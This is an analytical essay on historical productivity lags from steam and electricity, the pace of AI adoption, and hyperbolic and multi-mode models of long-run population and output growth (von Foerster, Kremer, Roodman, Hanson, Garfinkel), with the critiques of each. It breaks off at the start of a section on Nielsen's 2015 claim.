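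Owners of sound steam-powered factories had good reason to delay switching to electricity, because rebuilding meant scrapping a usable building and few architects or managers had experience with the new layout. Electricity also had to become cheap and reliable enough to buy from a power company.

The productivity figures fit this account. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of industry, which suggests a common cause. Electricity may have been that cause, but assembly lines also spread in the same decade, and new limits on immigration made labour scarcer, which gave factory owners another reason to reorganise.

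The apparent halving of the delay, from 80 years or more for steam to 40 for electricity and about 25 for computers, depends on the choice of starting dates. The figure for computers counts from the first microprocessor in 1971. Counting from the electronic machines of the 1940s, computers took about 50 years to reach their peak contribution, longer than electricity did. The starting date for AI is also unclear, since researchers built the first neural networks in the 1950s and most people first used a capable chatbot in 2022. Comin and Hobijn's estimates are better evidence that lags have shortened, because they cover many more cases, but they measure first use rather than the effect on output.

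### Why productivity can seem to fall first

Rebuilding work around a new technology costs money, and official statistics count the cost more fully than the result. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

A firm of 100 workers might sell $10 million of goods a year. If it moves ten workers to redesigning its processes and sales fall to $9 million, the statistics show the same number of workers producing 10% less. But the ten workers have been producing a better way of running the firm, and if that is worth $1 million, true productivity has not changed. Once the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to ordinary work and sales reach $11 million. The statistics now show a jump in productivity, but they overstate it because they don't count the redesign as an asset that the firm had to pay for.

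For a whole economy, the approximate error is

true productivity growth − measured growth = *a* × *g*(spending) − *b* × *g*(asset)

Here *a* is unmeasured spending as a share of output, *b* is the share of income that the unmeasured asset earns, and each *g* is a growth rate. Suppose that at first firms spend 2% of output on reorganisation and this spending grows by 20% a year, while the asset earns 1% of income and grows by 10% a year. The statistics then understate growth by 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 percentage points. Later the spending stops growing, while the asset earns 3% of income and grows by 5% a year. The statistics now overstate growth by 0.15 points.

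In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed, after adjusting for unmeasured assets connected with computer hardware and software. They inferred the value of these assets from how highly investors price firms that own a lot of computer capital. If investors were too optimistic, the estimate is too high.

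The J-curve is a sound explanation of how a useful technology can coincide with poor productivity figures, but it gives much weaker support for predicting that those figures will improve. Productivity also dips at a firm that spends heavily on a reorganisation that fails, and during the dip the statistics look the same as they would if the reorganisation were going to succeed.

### How fast AI is spreading

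Claims about the speed of AI adoption often compare different kinds of numbers, such as a count of registered users with a count of firms. Each pair of numbers in the table measures the same thing at two dates.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 100 million (2023) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) |
| American firms using AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
| Americans aged 18 to 64 using generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 55% (August 2025) |
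| Share of American working hours spent using it | 4.1% (November 2024) | 5.7% (August 2025) |

The first row comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Growth of 12-fold in about three years is a doubling roughly every ten months, and 1.2 billion people is about a seventh of the world's population. The second row comes from the US Census Bureau, which regularly surveys businesses. Shortly before November 2025, the Bureau reported a share of about 10%, but it was then asking only about AI use in producing goods and services. It later asked about use in any business function, so the jump between the two series is mostly due to the change in wording. On the newer question, the share rose by half a percentage point a month. At that pace, it would reach 50% in early 2031, though the middle of an S-curve is usually steeper.

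The last two rows come from surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who also compared generative AI with earlier technologies at a similar age. Nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, 55% of working-age adults used generative AI. The figure was about 20% for the personal computer and 30% for the internet three years after each one's first mass-market product. By this measure, generative AI has spread faster than either.

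The Census figure, however, measures how many firms have tried AI. It includes a firm where only a few employees draft emails with a chatbot, just as a count of electrified factories in 1905 would have included those that had only replaced their steam engine with an electric motor. The share of working hours spent using AI is closer to what Comin and Mestieri call intensity of use, and it is about a tenth of the share of people who use AI.

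Even this light use might raise productivity noticeably. Workers in the 2025 survey reported time savings equal to about 1.6% of all working hours. If they had turned all the saved time into equally valuable output, productivity would have risen by more than half a percent a year since ChatGPT's release, which is more than steam contributed at its peak. But these savings are workers' own guesses, whereas Crafts based his steam estimate on recorded costs and horsepower. An employee who finishes a report early may also have nothing else useful to do until somebody reorganises the work.

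### Whether diffusion will set the pace

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a forecast on this history. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, people's decisions to try them, and the slower changes in firms, laws and habits that let a whole economy benefit. They argue that better methods can arrive every few months, but institutions change only as fast as people can adapt, so AI's economic effects will unfold over decades.

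"AI as Normal Technology" predicts the slowest progress where mistakes can do serious harm, because a system that does well in tests can fail in use. One example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. The paper also objects to comparing how quickly people took up chatbots and personal computers. A computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, so faster early adoption is weak evidence of how deeply people will come to rely on AI.

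Cheap access is also a reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Electrification required power stations, wires and new buildings. People use chatbots over networks and devices they already own, and developers can deliver an improved version to everyone overnight. AI does need data centres and electricity, but its customers don't have to build them. This explains the rapid growth in users well. It explains less about how firms will reorganise, because the factory owners David described were held back by their buildings and habits even when power was available.

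People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system might do much of the reorganising itself by reading a firm's documents, writing the software that connects its departments and training its staff. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that firms would take on an AI system with the abilities of a good employee faster than they take on people, because it could absorb a company's files in minutes and pass on what it learned to every copy. He concludes that people who blame slow adoption on the time new technologies normally take to spread are often overlooking skills that the systems still lack.

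If Patel is right, history is a poor guide to AI that can replace whole workers, but a reasonable one for AI that cannot. His argument leaves out obstacles unrelated to skill. A hospital must decide who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, and a regulator may require a human signature. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said he expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly, because large companies put even an easily installed coding tool through legal and security reviews.

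Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, challenged the essay more directly in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that many professionals, including doctors, were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions. They also argued that slow diffusion would not restrain AI developers, who need few outside permissions to use AI in their own research. In a later article on AI, Crafts made a related argument that the Industrial Revolution mattered less for its early productivity gains than for "the invention of a new method of invention". He thinks AI might play the same part if it makes research more productive. The history of steam and electricity is strong evidence about how quickly AI will change farms, hospitals and factories, but much weaker evidence about how quickly it will change AI developers' own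 research.

For the rest of the economy, one way to test the two accounts is to compare how quickly new and established companies change. A factory built in 1920 could have a motor on every machine from the first day, while older factories had to wait until rebuilding was worthwhile. A company founded today can likewise design its work around AI. If AI can do the reorganising, established companies should change almost as quickly as new ones. If organisation remains the obstacle, most of the gains will come only when new companies grow large enough to displace the old.

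## Curves fitted to world population and output over ten thousand years

Steam and electricity took decades to raise output, but their history covers only about 250 years. Some researchers have looked for a longer pattern by fitting a single curve to world population or output over thousands of years. These curves fit the past well, and when extended they reach infinity within this century, on 13 November 2026 in the best-known case.

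### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the standard equation for a growing population, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the number of individuals and *a* is births minus deaths per individual. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food. This gives an S-curve, which describes fruit fly populations in milk bottles reasonably well.

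Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people might be different. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting its members. They therefore let *a* rise with population, in proportion to *N*^(1/*k*). The solution is

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *t*₀ is the date at which population becomes infinite. They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and found

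*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. Because *k* is almost exactly 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half the time left before *t*₀. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17.

The margin of error on *t*₀ was five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke. TIME reported that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to a real danger and did not expect an infinite population. He wanted governments to adopt the paper's "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the birth rate down to the death rate, perhaps by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

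In 2000 there were 26.87 years left, and 26.87^0.99 is 26.0, so the formula gives 179 billion divided by 26.0, or 6.9 billion people. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) compiles the population counts used here up to 1990.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
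| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

For 30 years the formula's population figures were too low. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*), was right when it was published, but the growth rate was already falling. Under the formula, population should have grown by 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. It actually grew by 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. The break from the formula was visible in growth rates about a decade before it was visible in population totals.

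The 1960 paper also claims that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This agreement shows only that the older population estimates lie near the same curve as the newer ones. It does not show that the formula forecasts successfully, because the predicted date was still in the future when the paper was published.

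### Why population left the curve

The cause was the demographic transition. After the Second World War, vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides cut death rates quickly in poor countries while birth rates stayed high, so for a while population grew even faster than the formula predicted. Then birth rates fell too, from about five children per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures cited in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

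The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* blames a different omission, the lack of any limit on resources, but that explanation fits the facts poorly. Birth rates fell first and furthest in rich countries, where food was most plentiful, and the world's food supply per person rose as population growth slowed. Parents had fewer children as they became richer, whereas fruit flies in a bottle reproduce less as food runs short.

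According to the same post, the curve also fits the data reasonably well if doomsday is moved to 2100 and *k* is raised to 1.17. The fit is looser than this suggests, because a curve with those values that matches the population of 2020 gives about 4.1 billion people for 1960, a third too many. Still, a date from this kind of curve deserves little trust, since changing two numbers after the event postpones doomsday by 73 years.

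### Kremer's explanation of the pattern

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that population growth rises with population. Kremer derived the same relationship from two older ideas in economics, Malthus's theory that technology limits population and the theory that more people produce more inventions.

Start with inventions. Suppose each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas. Ideas also differ from ploughs in that any number of people can use one at the same time, so an invention costs no more in a world of a billion people than in a world of a million. If *A* is the level of technology, *p* the population and *g* the research productivity of each person, technology grows at the rate

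(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *gp*

The rest of the model is Malthus's mechanism, as in the example of the village with the better plough. With land fixed, output is *Ap*^α, where α is less than 1, so income per person is *Ap*^(α−1).

Population *p* grows until income per person, *Ap*^(α−1), is back at the level *m* where births and deaths balance. Setting the two equal gives *p*^(1−α) = *A*/*m*. Since *m* is constant, the growth rate of population times (1 − α) equals the growth rate of technology, *A*. If α is two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

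Putting the steps together gives

(d*p*/d*t*) / *p* = *gp* / (1 − α)

Everything on the right except *p* is constant, so the growth rate of population is proportional to population, as in the doomsday equation.

Kremer argues that because ideas cross borders, his model applies to the whole world, or to any region that was completely cut off from the rest. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. The model therefore doesn't imply that India and China should have become the richest or most inventive countries, even though they had enormous populations for centuries.

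### How well the model fits

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. He found that each additional billion people was associated with an increase of 0.52 percentage points in yearly population growth. The estimated growth rate at a population of zero was close to zero, as the model requires. The table compares recorded growth with the growth this relationship implies.

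| From | Population (millions) | Recorded growth per year | Growth from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

In Kremer's model, population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That figure overstates how well the model fits, because growth was close to zero in all the early periods and the few fast ones after 1800 dominate the result. When Kremer gives long periods more weight than short ones, the share drops to 62%. The relationship also holds in three other sets of population estimates, though one has only five periods. The ancient figures in all of them are rough.

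Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. For example, each invention might make the next one easier, and the number of people might hardly matter. Kremer shows that this would match the population record if the growth rate of technology rose with the cube of its level. But he thinks technology doubled after the Second World War, which would have made its growth rate eight times as high, and the growth rate didn't rise by anything close to that.

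A similar objection applies to Kremer's simplest version. World population doubled between 1960 and 2000, so technology should have been advancing twice as fast by 2000, but productivity figures show no such increase. The economist Charles Jones had already made this point in 1992. He proposed that ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so that in the long run technology's growth rate is proportional to population's growth rate, not its size. Kremer accepts this possibility and shows that it changes the fit to the population record very little.

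The forecast depends a great deal on whether Kremer's simple model or Jones's version is used. If world population stops growing and each person's research effort stays the same, technology keeps advancing at a constant percentage rate in Kremer's model, but that rate falls towards zero in Jones's. Ten thousand years of population figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

Kremer's fuller model also includes the demographic transition. The number of children people have limits how fast population can grow. Once technology grows faster than that limit, income rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. If population can grow by at most 2% a year, Kremer's estimate of 0.52 percentage points of growth per billion people implies that the limit is reached at roughly 3.8 billion. The world passed that number in the early 1970s, soon after population growth peaked. This match gives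 the model only limited support, because the 2% is itself taken from the peak, and birth rates had already begun to fall when Kremer wrote. But the model does explain the break in the trend, which would otherwise count against the theory.

### The islands

Kremer's second test compares technology across isolated regions instead of using growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. For thousands of years these places had almost no contact. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people to invent things and should have advanced further by 1500, just after Columbus's voyage.

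| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

Kremer ranks these regions in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunters and gatherers, but they had boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, all of which the Tasmanians lacked. The Tasmanians had also stopped making the bone tools their ancestors had used. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

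Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if technology were unrelated to size, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. That is decent evidence of a link for a sample of four or five, but it cannot show that population was the reason. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and people had lived in the Old World far longer than in the Americas. Either could produce the same ranking.

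The model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. It gets from the density of 10,000 BCE to the Old World's density in 1500 only if population has about six times as strong an effect as Kremer found in the growth figures. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate. Kremer offers several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality and dates of separation, but admits that the model may be too crude.

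### Roodman's model of world output

Population was a good measure of technology while extra food led to extra people. After the demographic transition, more of the gain from better technology went into income, so a curve for total output might still fit after the population curve stopped fitting. Roodman (2020) fitted such a curve for Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. His figures for gross world product run from $1.6 billion in 1990 prices in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

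Simplified, his equation is

growth rate = *sY*^*B* + δ + random shock

where *Y* is gross world product, *s* sets the strength of the effect and δ allows for steady gains or losses that do not depend on size. The important number is *B*. If it were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Any value above zero makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving δ and the shocks aside, each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

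The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last, as in Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, but in this model they also change later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its growth, which delays later development. When Roodman simulated 20 alternative histories from the same starting point, one reached infinity before 3000 BCE, and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

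He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output a possibility rather than a certainty. But starting from output in 2019, the model puts the probability that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output is 2047, plus or minus 16 years at 95% confidence, and the model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by 30% a year or more by 2043. The 16-year margin covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median. It doesn't include how much random events could shift the actual date, or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

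Roodman checked the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and seeing where the next figure fell among thousands of simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the simulated range. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the range. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

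World output has recently grown much more slowly than the fitted curve implies. On a hyperbolic curve without shocks, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of *B* and the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity. With *B* at 0.55 and infinity in 2047, output should have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. The same curve rises by nearly 70% between 2019 and 2026, while the actual world economy has grown by about a fifth. If we keep the same *B* but start from the actual growth rate of 3.7%, the curve reaches infinity in about 2069. The median date of 2047 therefore assumes that growth returns to the earlier trend.

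### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, but he thinks we can learn something from the result about how economies work. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, part of each year's output goes into new machines and buildings, while technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects. Growth then settles at a constant rate, largely because the model assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. Real societies spend some of their output on research, so in Roodman's model output also improves technology.

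He illustrates the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units of each input in the next generation instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Because each input has tripled, output grows ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

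This argument concerns the direction of change and omits factors that would slow it. In the equations, every invention spreads across the world instantly, but Comin and Hobijn found that even recent technologies take years to reach most countries. Roodman recognises that such delays would prevent output from becoming infinite, though it could still become very large.

He also tried adding natural resources that renew slowly and shrink as output grows. In that simulation, output soars, resources run down and the economy collapses. He therefore reads the curve as evidence that the world economy is unstable and could surge or crash, with AI the most likely cause of a surge. This conclusion is more defensible than a predicted date, but it depends on technology and population both responding to output, and the demographic transition changed how population responds.

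### Whether people or output drove the acceleration

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots growth against the size of the world economy and notes that the cause of the past acceleration is ambiguous. If growth sped up because there were more people to have ideas, the acceleration should have ended when birth rates fell, but it might resume if growth sped up because a larger economy could invest more in new technology. The analysis estimates that each doubling of output multiplied the growth rate by between 1.4 and 1.7, which is close to Roodman's estimate. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the two analyses rely on much of the same data.

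Figures from before about 1800 can't show whether growth depended on population or on output. Most people lived near subsistence, so the two rose almost in step, and a curve that fits one will roughly fit the other. They diverged only in the last two centuries, and the recent evidence suggests that population matters more. World output grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973. It grew more slowly between 2000 and 2019, when the world economy was several times larger but population growth had slowed. The comparison is imperfect because some of the earlier growth came from rebuilding after the war, but higher output alone clearly did not keep growth accelerating.

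The blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, dates the break in accelerating growth to around 1960. For most of history, he argues, a richer world could feed more people, and some of them invented things that made it richer. The Industrial Revolution replaced much human labour with machines, which kept output growing but could not invent things themselves. Once greater wealth stopped leading to more people, it no longer automatically increased the number of inventors. He suggests that AI could restore the link if money could buy artificial researchers.

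1960 is too exact a date for the end of the trend. Birth rates in Britain had been falling since the 1870s, and the leading economies had stopped accelerating well before world population growth peaked. Wealth also kept adding researchers after 1960 by means other than population growth, because richer countries sent more people to university and employed more of them in laboratories. Alexander acknowledges this and suggests that new ideas also became harder to find. His explanation is still the best available account of why the population and output curves stopped fitting the data within a few decades of each other.

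Roodman is less sure that the trend has ended. He argues that economists can easily explain accelerating growth but can get constant growth only by assuming it, so the steady growth of the last two centuries might be a pause. Davidson gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that the same theories explain both the acceleration and the steady growth once they include the demographic transition. Labour, capital and technology all used to increase when output did, and growth accelerated. Then richer parents began having fewer children, so higher output no longer brought a larger workforce. On this account, there is no reason to expect growth to speed up again unless something else increases with output as the workforce once did.

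The 1960 curve matched two thousand years of estimates to within about 7%, yet 60 years later it was wrong by a factor of more than three. A close fit can reveal a pattern and, together with a model like Kremer's, suggest a cause, but it cannot show that the cause is still operating, because all the data come from the past. Researchers had to look at birth rates to see that the cause had stopped operating. The forum post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* sensibly advises against using Roodman's model to predict when transformative AI will arrive, but considers it a good answer to anyone who says that a large rise in the growth rate would be unprecedented.

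## One continuous acceleration or a few separate revolutions

Kremer and Roodman fitted their curves to estimates for periods when no one counted population or output. If the estimates are accurate, they suggest that a single process sped up growth for ten thousand years. Otherwise, the record fits equally well with long stretches of slow growth separated by one or two revolutions, which is closer to the account most economic historians give. The two readings imply different odds of another acceleration.

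### Where the ancient figures come from

Most countries held no modern census until the nineteenth century. For earlier populations, economists usually use the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones wrote that there was almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they gave population figures back to 400 BCE. They filled gaps by working backwards from later censuses, judging how many people a type of economy could feed, and borrowing from neighbouring countries. Their estimate for Afghanistan, for example, is exactly half their estimate for Iran at every date before 1900.

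Kremer's population figures back to 10,000 BCE come from the Atlas. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel traces the figures before 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph.

DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, then built his estimates of world output on Kremer's population figures. He had no records of ancient incomes, so he assigned higher incomes to centuries with faster population growth, on the theory that better-fed families raise more children. He argued that another population source would have worked as well, because the sources agree closely except for one estimate for around 5000 BCE that is eight times the others. His output series before 1500 is therefore largely the population series in another form, and it can't serve as separate evidence of acceleration.

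Angus Maddison's tables, which the Maddison Project now maintains, have the same problem. Maddison revised 23% of the Atlas's country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500, and kept most of the rest. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, considers six population datasets. Agreement among such datasets is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because McEvedy and Jones wanted their world totals to be consistent with earlier ones.

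They also expected an exponentially rising curve, and defended a low world total for 1 CE partly because it fit that curve better. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post by an ancient historian, criticizes the Atlas and similar works for this. It adds that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

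The evidence that population growth accelerated before 1500 depends more on the estimate for 1 CE than on any other. In Kremer's series, growth averages 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.061% a year from then to 1500. If the population in 1 CE was 231 million instead of 170 million, the two rates are equal, and if it was higher, growth slowed. McEvedy and Jones assumed steady growth, but their low figure for 1 CE makes growth before that date look slower and growth after it look faster.

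### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used DeLong's figures to argue for a different pattern. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides history into a few long periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes. The economy doubles at a constant pace within each mode, then moves to a much faster mode. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced DeLong's population figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence.

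| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

The first row tracks the size of the largest animal brain, which Hanson includes for comparison. The others track world output.

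To join two modes, he used a formula economists apply to inputs that can partly replace each other. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, the total is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. The economy's growth rate is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is

*w* = *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

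The larger *a* is, the faster the switch. In Hanson's best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise as much, from roughly 1806 to 2234, which is 68 of its doubling times. Hanson suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial inventions improved farms.

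He admits that a date of 2020 for the start of industry's dominance is hard to take literally, because it would put much of the twentieth century's non-farm economy in the old mode. A simpler version, which adds exponentials together, fits almost as well but needs four of them. It splits industry into a mode that doubles every 58 years, dominant from 1730, and one that doubles every 15 years, dominant from 1903.

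Both versions differ from the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. But each has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano objected that a model with so many more parameters ought to fit much better.

Forecasts are a fairer test. Hanson's four-exponential version, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and DeLong's figures show a 37-fold rise. The version in the table, which Hanson prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise. But its fitted values imply growth of about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, when the world economy grew by about 3.7% a year. Up to 0.7 percentage points of that gap might be because official figures, unlike DeLong's, make no allowance for new goods.

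### How much two transitions can support

Hanson then asked what another mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, an estimate he called remarkably precise.

The forecast's precision depends on including the growth of animal brains. World output has moved from one growth mode to another only twice, with speed-ups of 246-fold and 144-fold. If we treat these as two random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range that should contain a third draw 95% of the time puts the next doubling time anywhere from about 12 years, which would be a slowdown, to about 50 minutes. Adding the step from brains to hunting narrows the range to between about three days and eight weeks. But that step uses the growth of the largest animal brain over 550 million years, which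 is not economic growth, and it is hard to see why it should help predict how fast a future economy will double.

The estimate also depends on the formula. In the four-exponential version, the next doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's own summary changed as he revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an email announcing an early draft, gave a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of the final version (Hanson 2000) says only that the record "weakly suggests" a mode that might double in days.

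The date is even less certain. If industry had lasted through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next growth mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson published. Other ways of counting gave him dates from 2067 to 2120.

The estimated odds of another transition depend on whether a forecaster counts years or doublings of output. Two transitions in the last 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which implies a chance of under 2% per century. On Hanson's figures, output has doubled about 26 times since two million BCE, or about 13 times per transition. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles more than four times in a century, which implies a chance of about 28%. Christiano prefers to count doublings because more happens in a century when the economy is growing quickly. That seems sensible, but two transitions are too few to show that he is right.

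### Garfinkel's test and Roodman's reply

Garfinkel examined what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He compared it with the view that there was a one-off change in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Because both theories were meant to explain growth after 1800, data from that period can't distinguish between them, so he concentrated on earlier growth.

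For the Atlas-based population figures up to 1700, he fitted

growth rate = *aP*^*b*

where *P* is population and *b* plays the same part as Roodman's *B*, so that 0 means exponential growth and 1 is Kremer's model. His range for *b* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. He gives the result little weight, because the data are so poor.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological series that economists had not used. Archaeologists date charcoal, seeds and bones by their radioactive carbon and treat a larger number of finds from a period as a sign of more people. In Britain and Ireland, for example, the number of finds rises steeply between about 4000 and 3850 BCE, when cereal farming arrived. Several regions show similar surges at different dates, which looks more like a series of local revolutions than a smooth acceleration. However, people who take up farming also leave different remains, so more finds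 may not mean more people. Garfinkel put the chance that these series are useless for his question at about a third.

He concluded that the hypothesis had very little empirical support and that a one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well, though he didn't claim to have proved the transition theory. Above all, he thought that researchers do not know how fast the world grew before modern times.

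Roodman replied that Garfinkel should have tested whether the exponent *B* is above 0, not whether it is 1, because any positive value makes growth accelerate. Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. Population grew about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, which would multiply the growth rate by 100 if *B* is 1 but by only 10 if *B* is 0.5. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His range excludes 1 but includes both 0 and 0.5, so it counts against Kremer's version but leaves open whether growth was accelerating more gently.

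Roodman also complained that nobody had written down a simple theory that produces separate revolutions. Hanson's formula, taken literally, implies that industry already existed two million years ago and grew unnoticed until it was large enough to matter. Garfinkel pointed to existing models in which a modern sector overtakes farming once technology passes some threshold. Roodman granted that growth may have sped up in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

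Garfinkel's better arguments don't rely on population data. Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the inventions of the Industrial Revolution, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technological progress. Before then, growth in China had come mostly from new crops and newly cleared land, and pre-industrial economies everywhere got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Kremer's model applies to the world as a whole, so it doesn't predict where the breakthrough would happen, but Britain would be a surprising place for it if population were the main influence on invention.

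### A claim that there was no take-off

*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, by Ron Nielsen (2015), goes much further than Roodman and argues that the Industrial Revolution did nothing to speed up population growth. Nielsen plots 1 divided by population, which turns the simplest hyperbola into a straight line, and finds no downward bend around 1800 or at any other point between 1400 and 1950.

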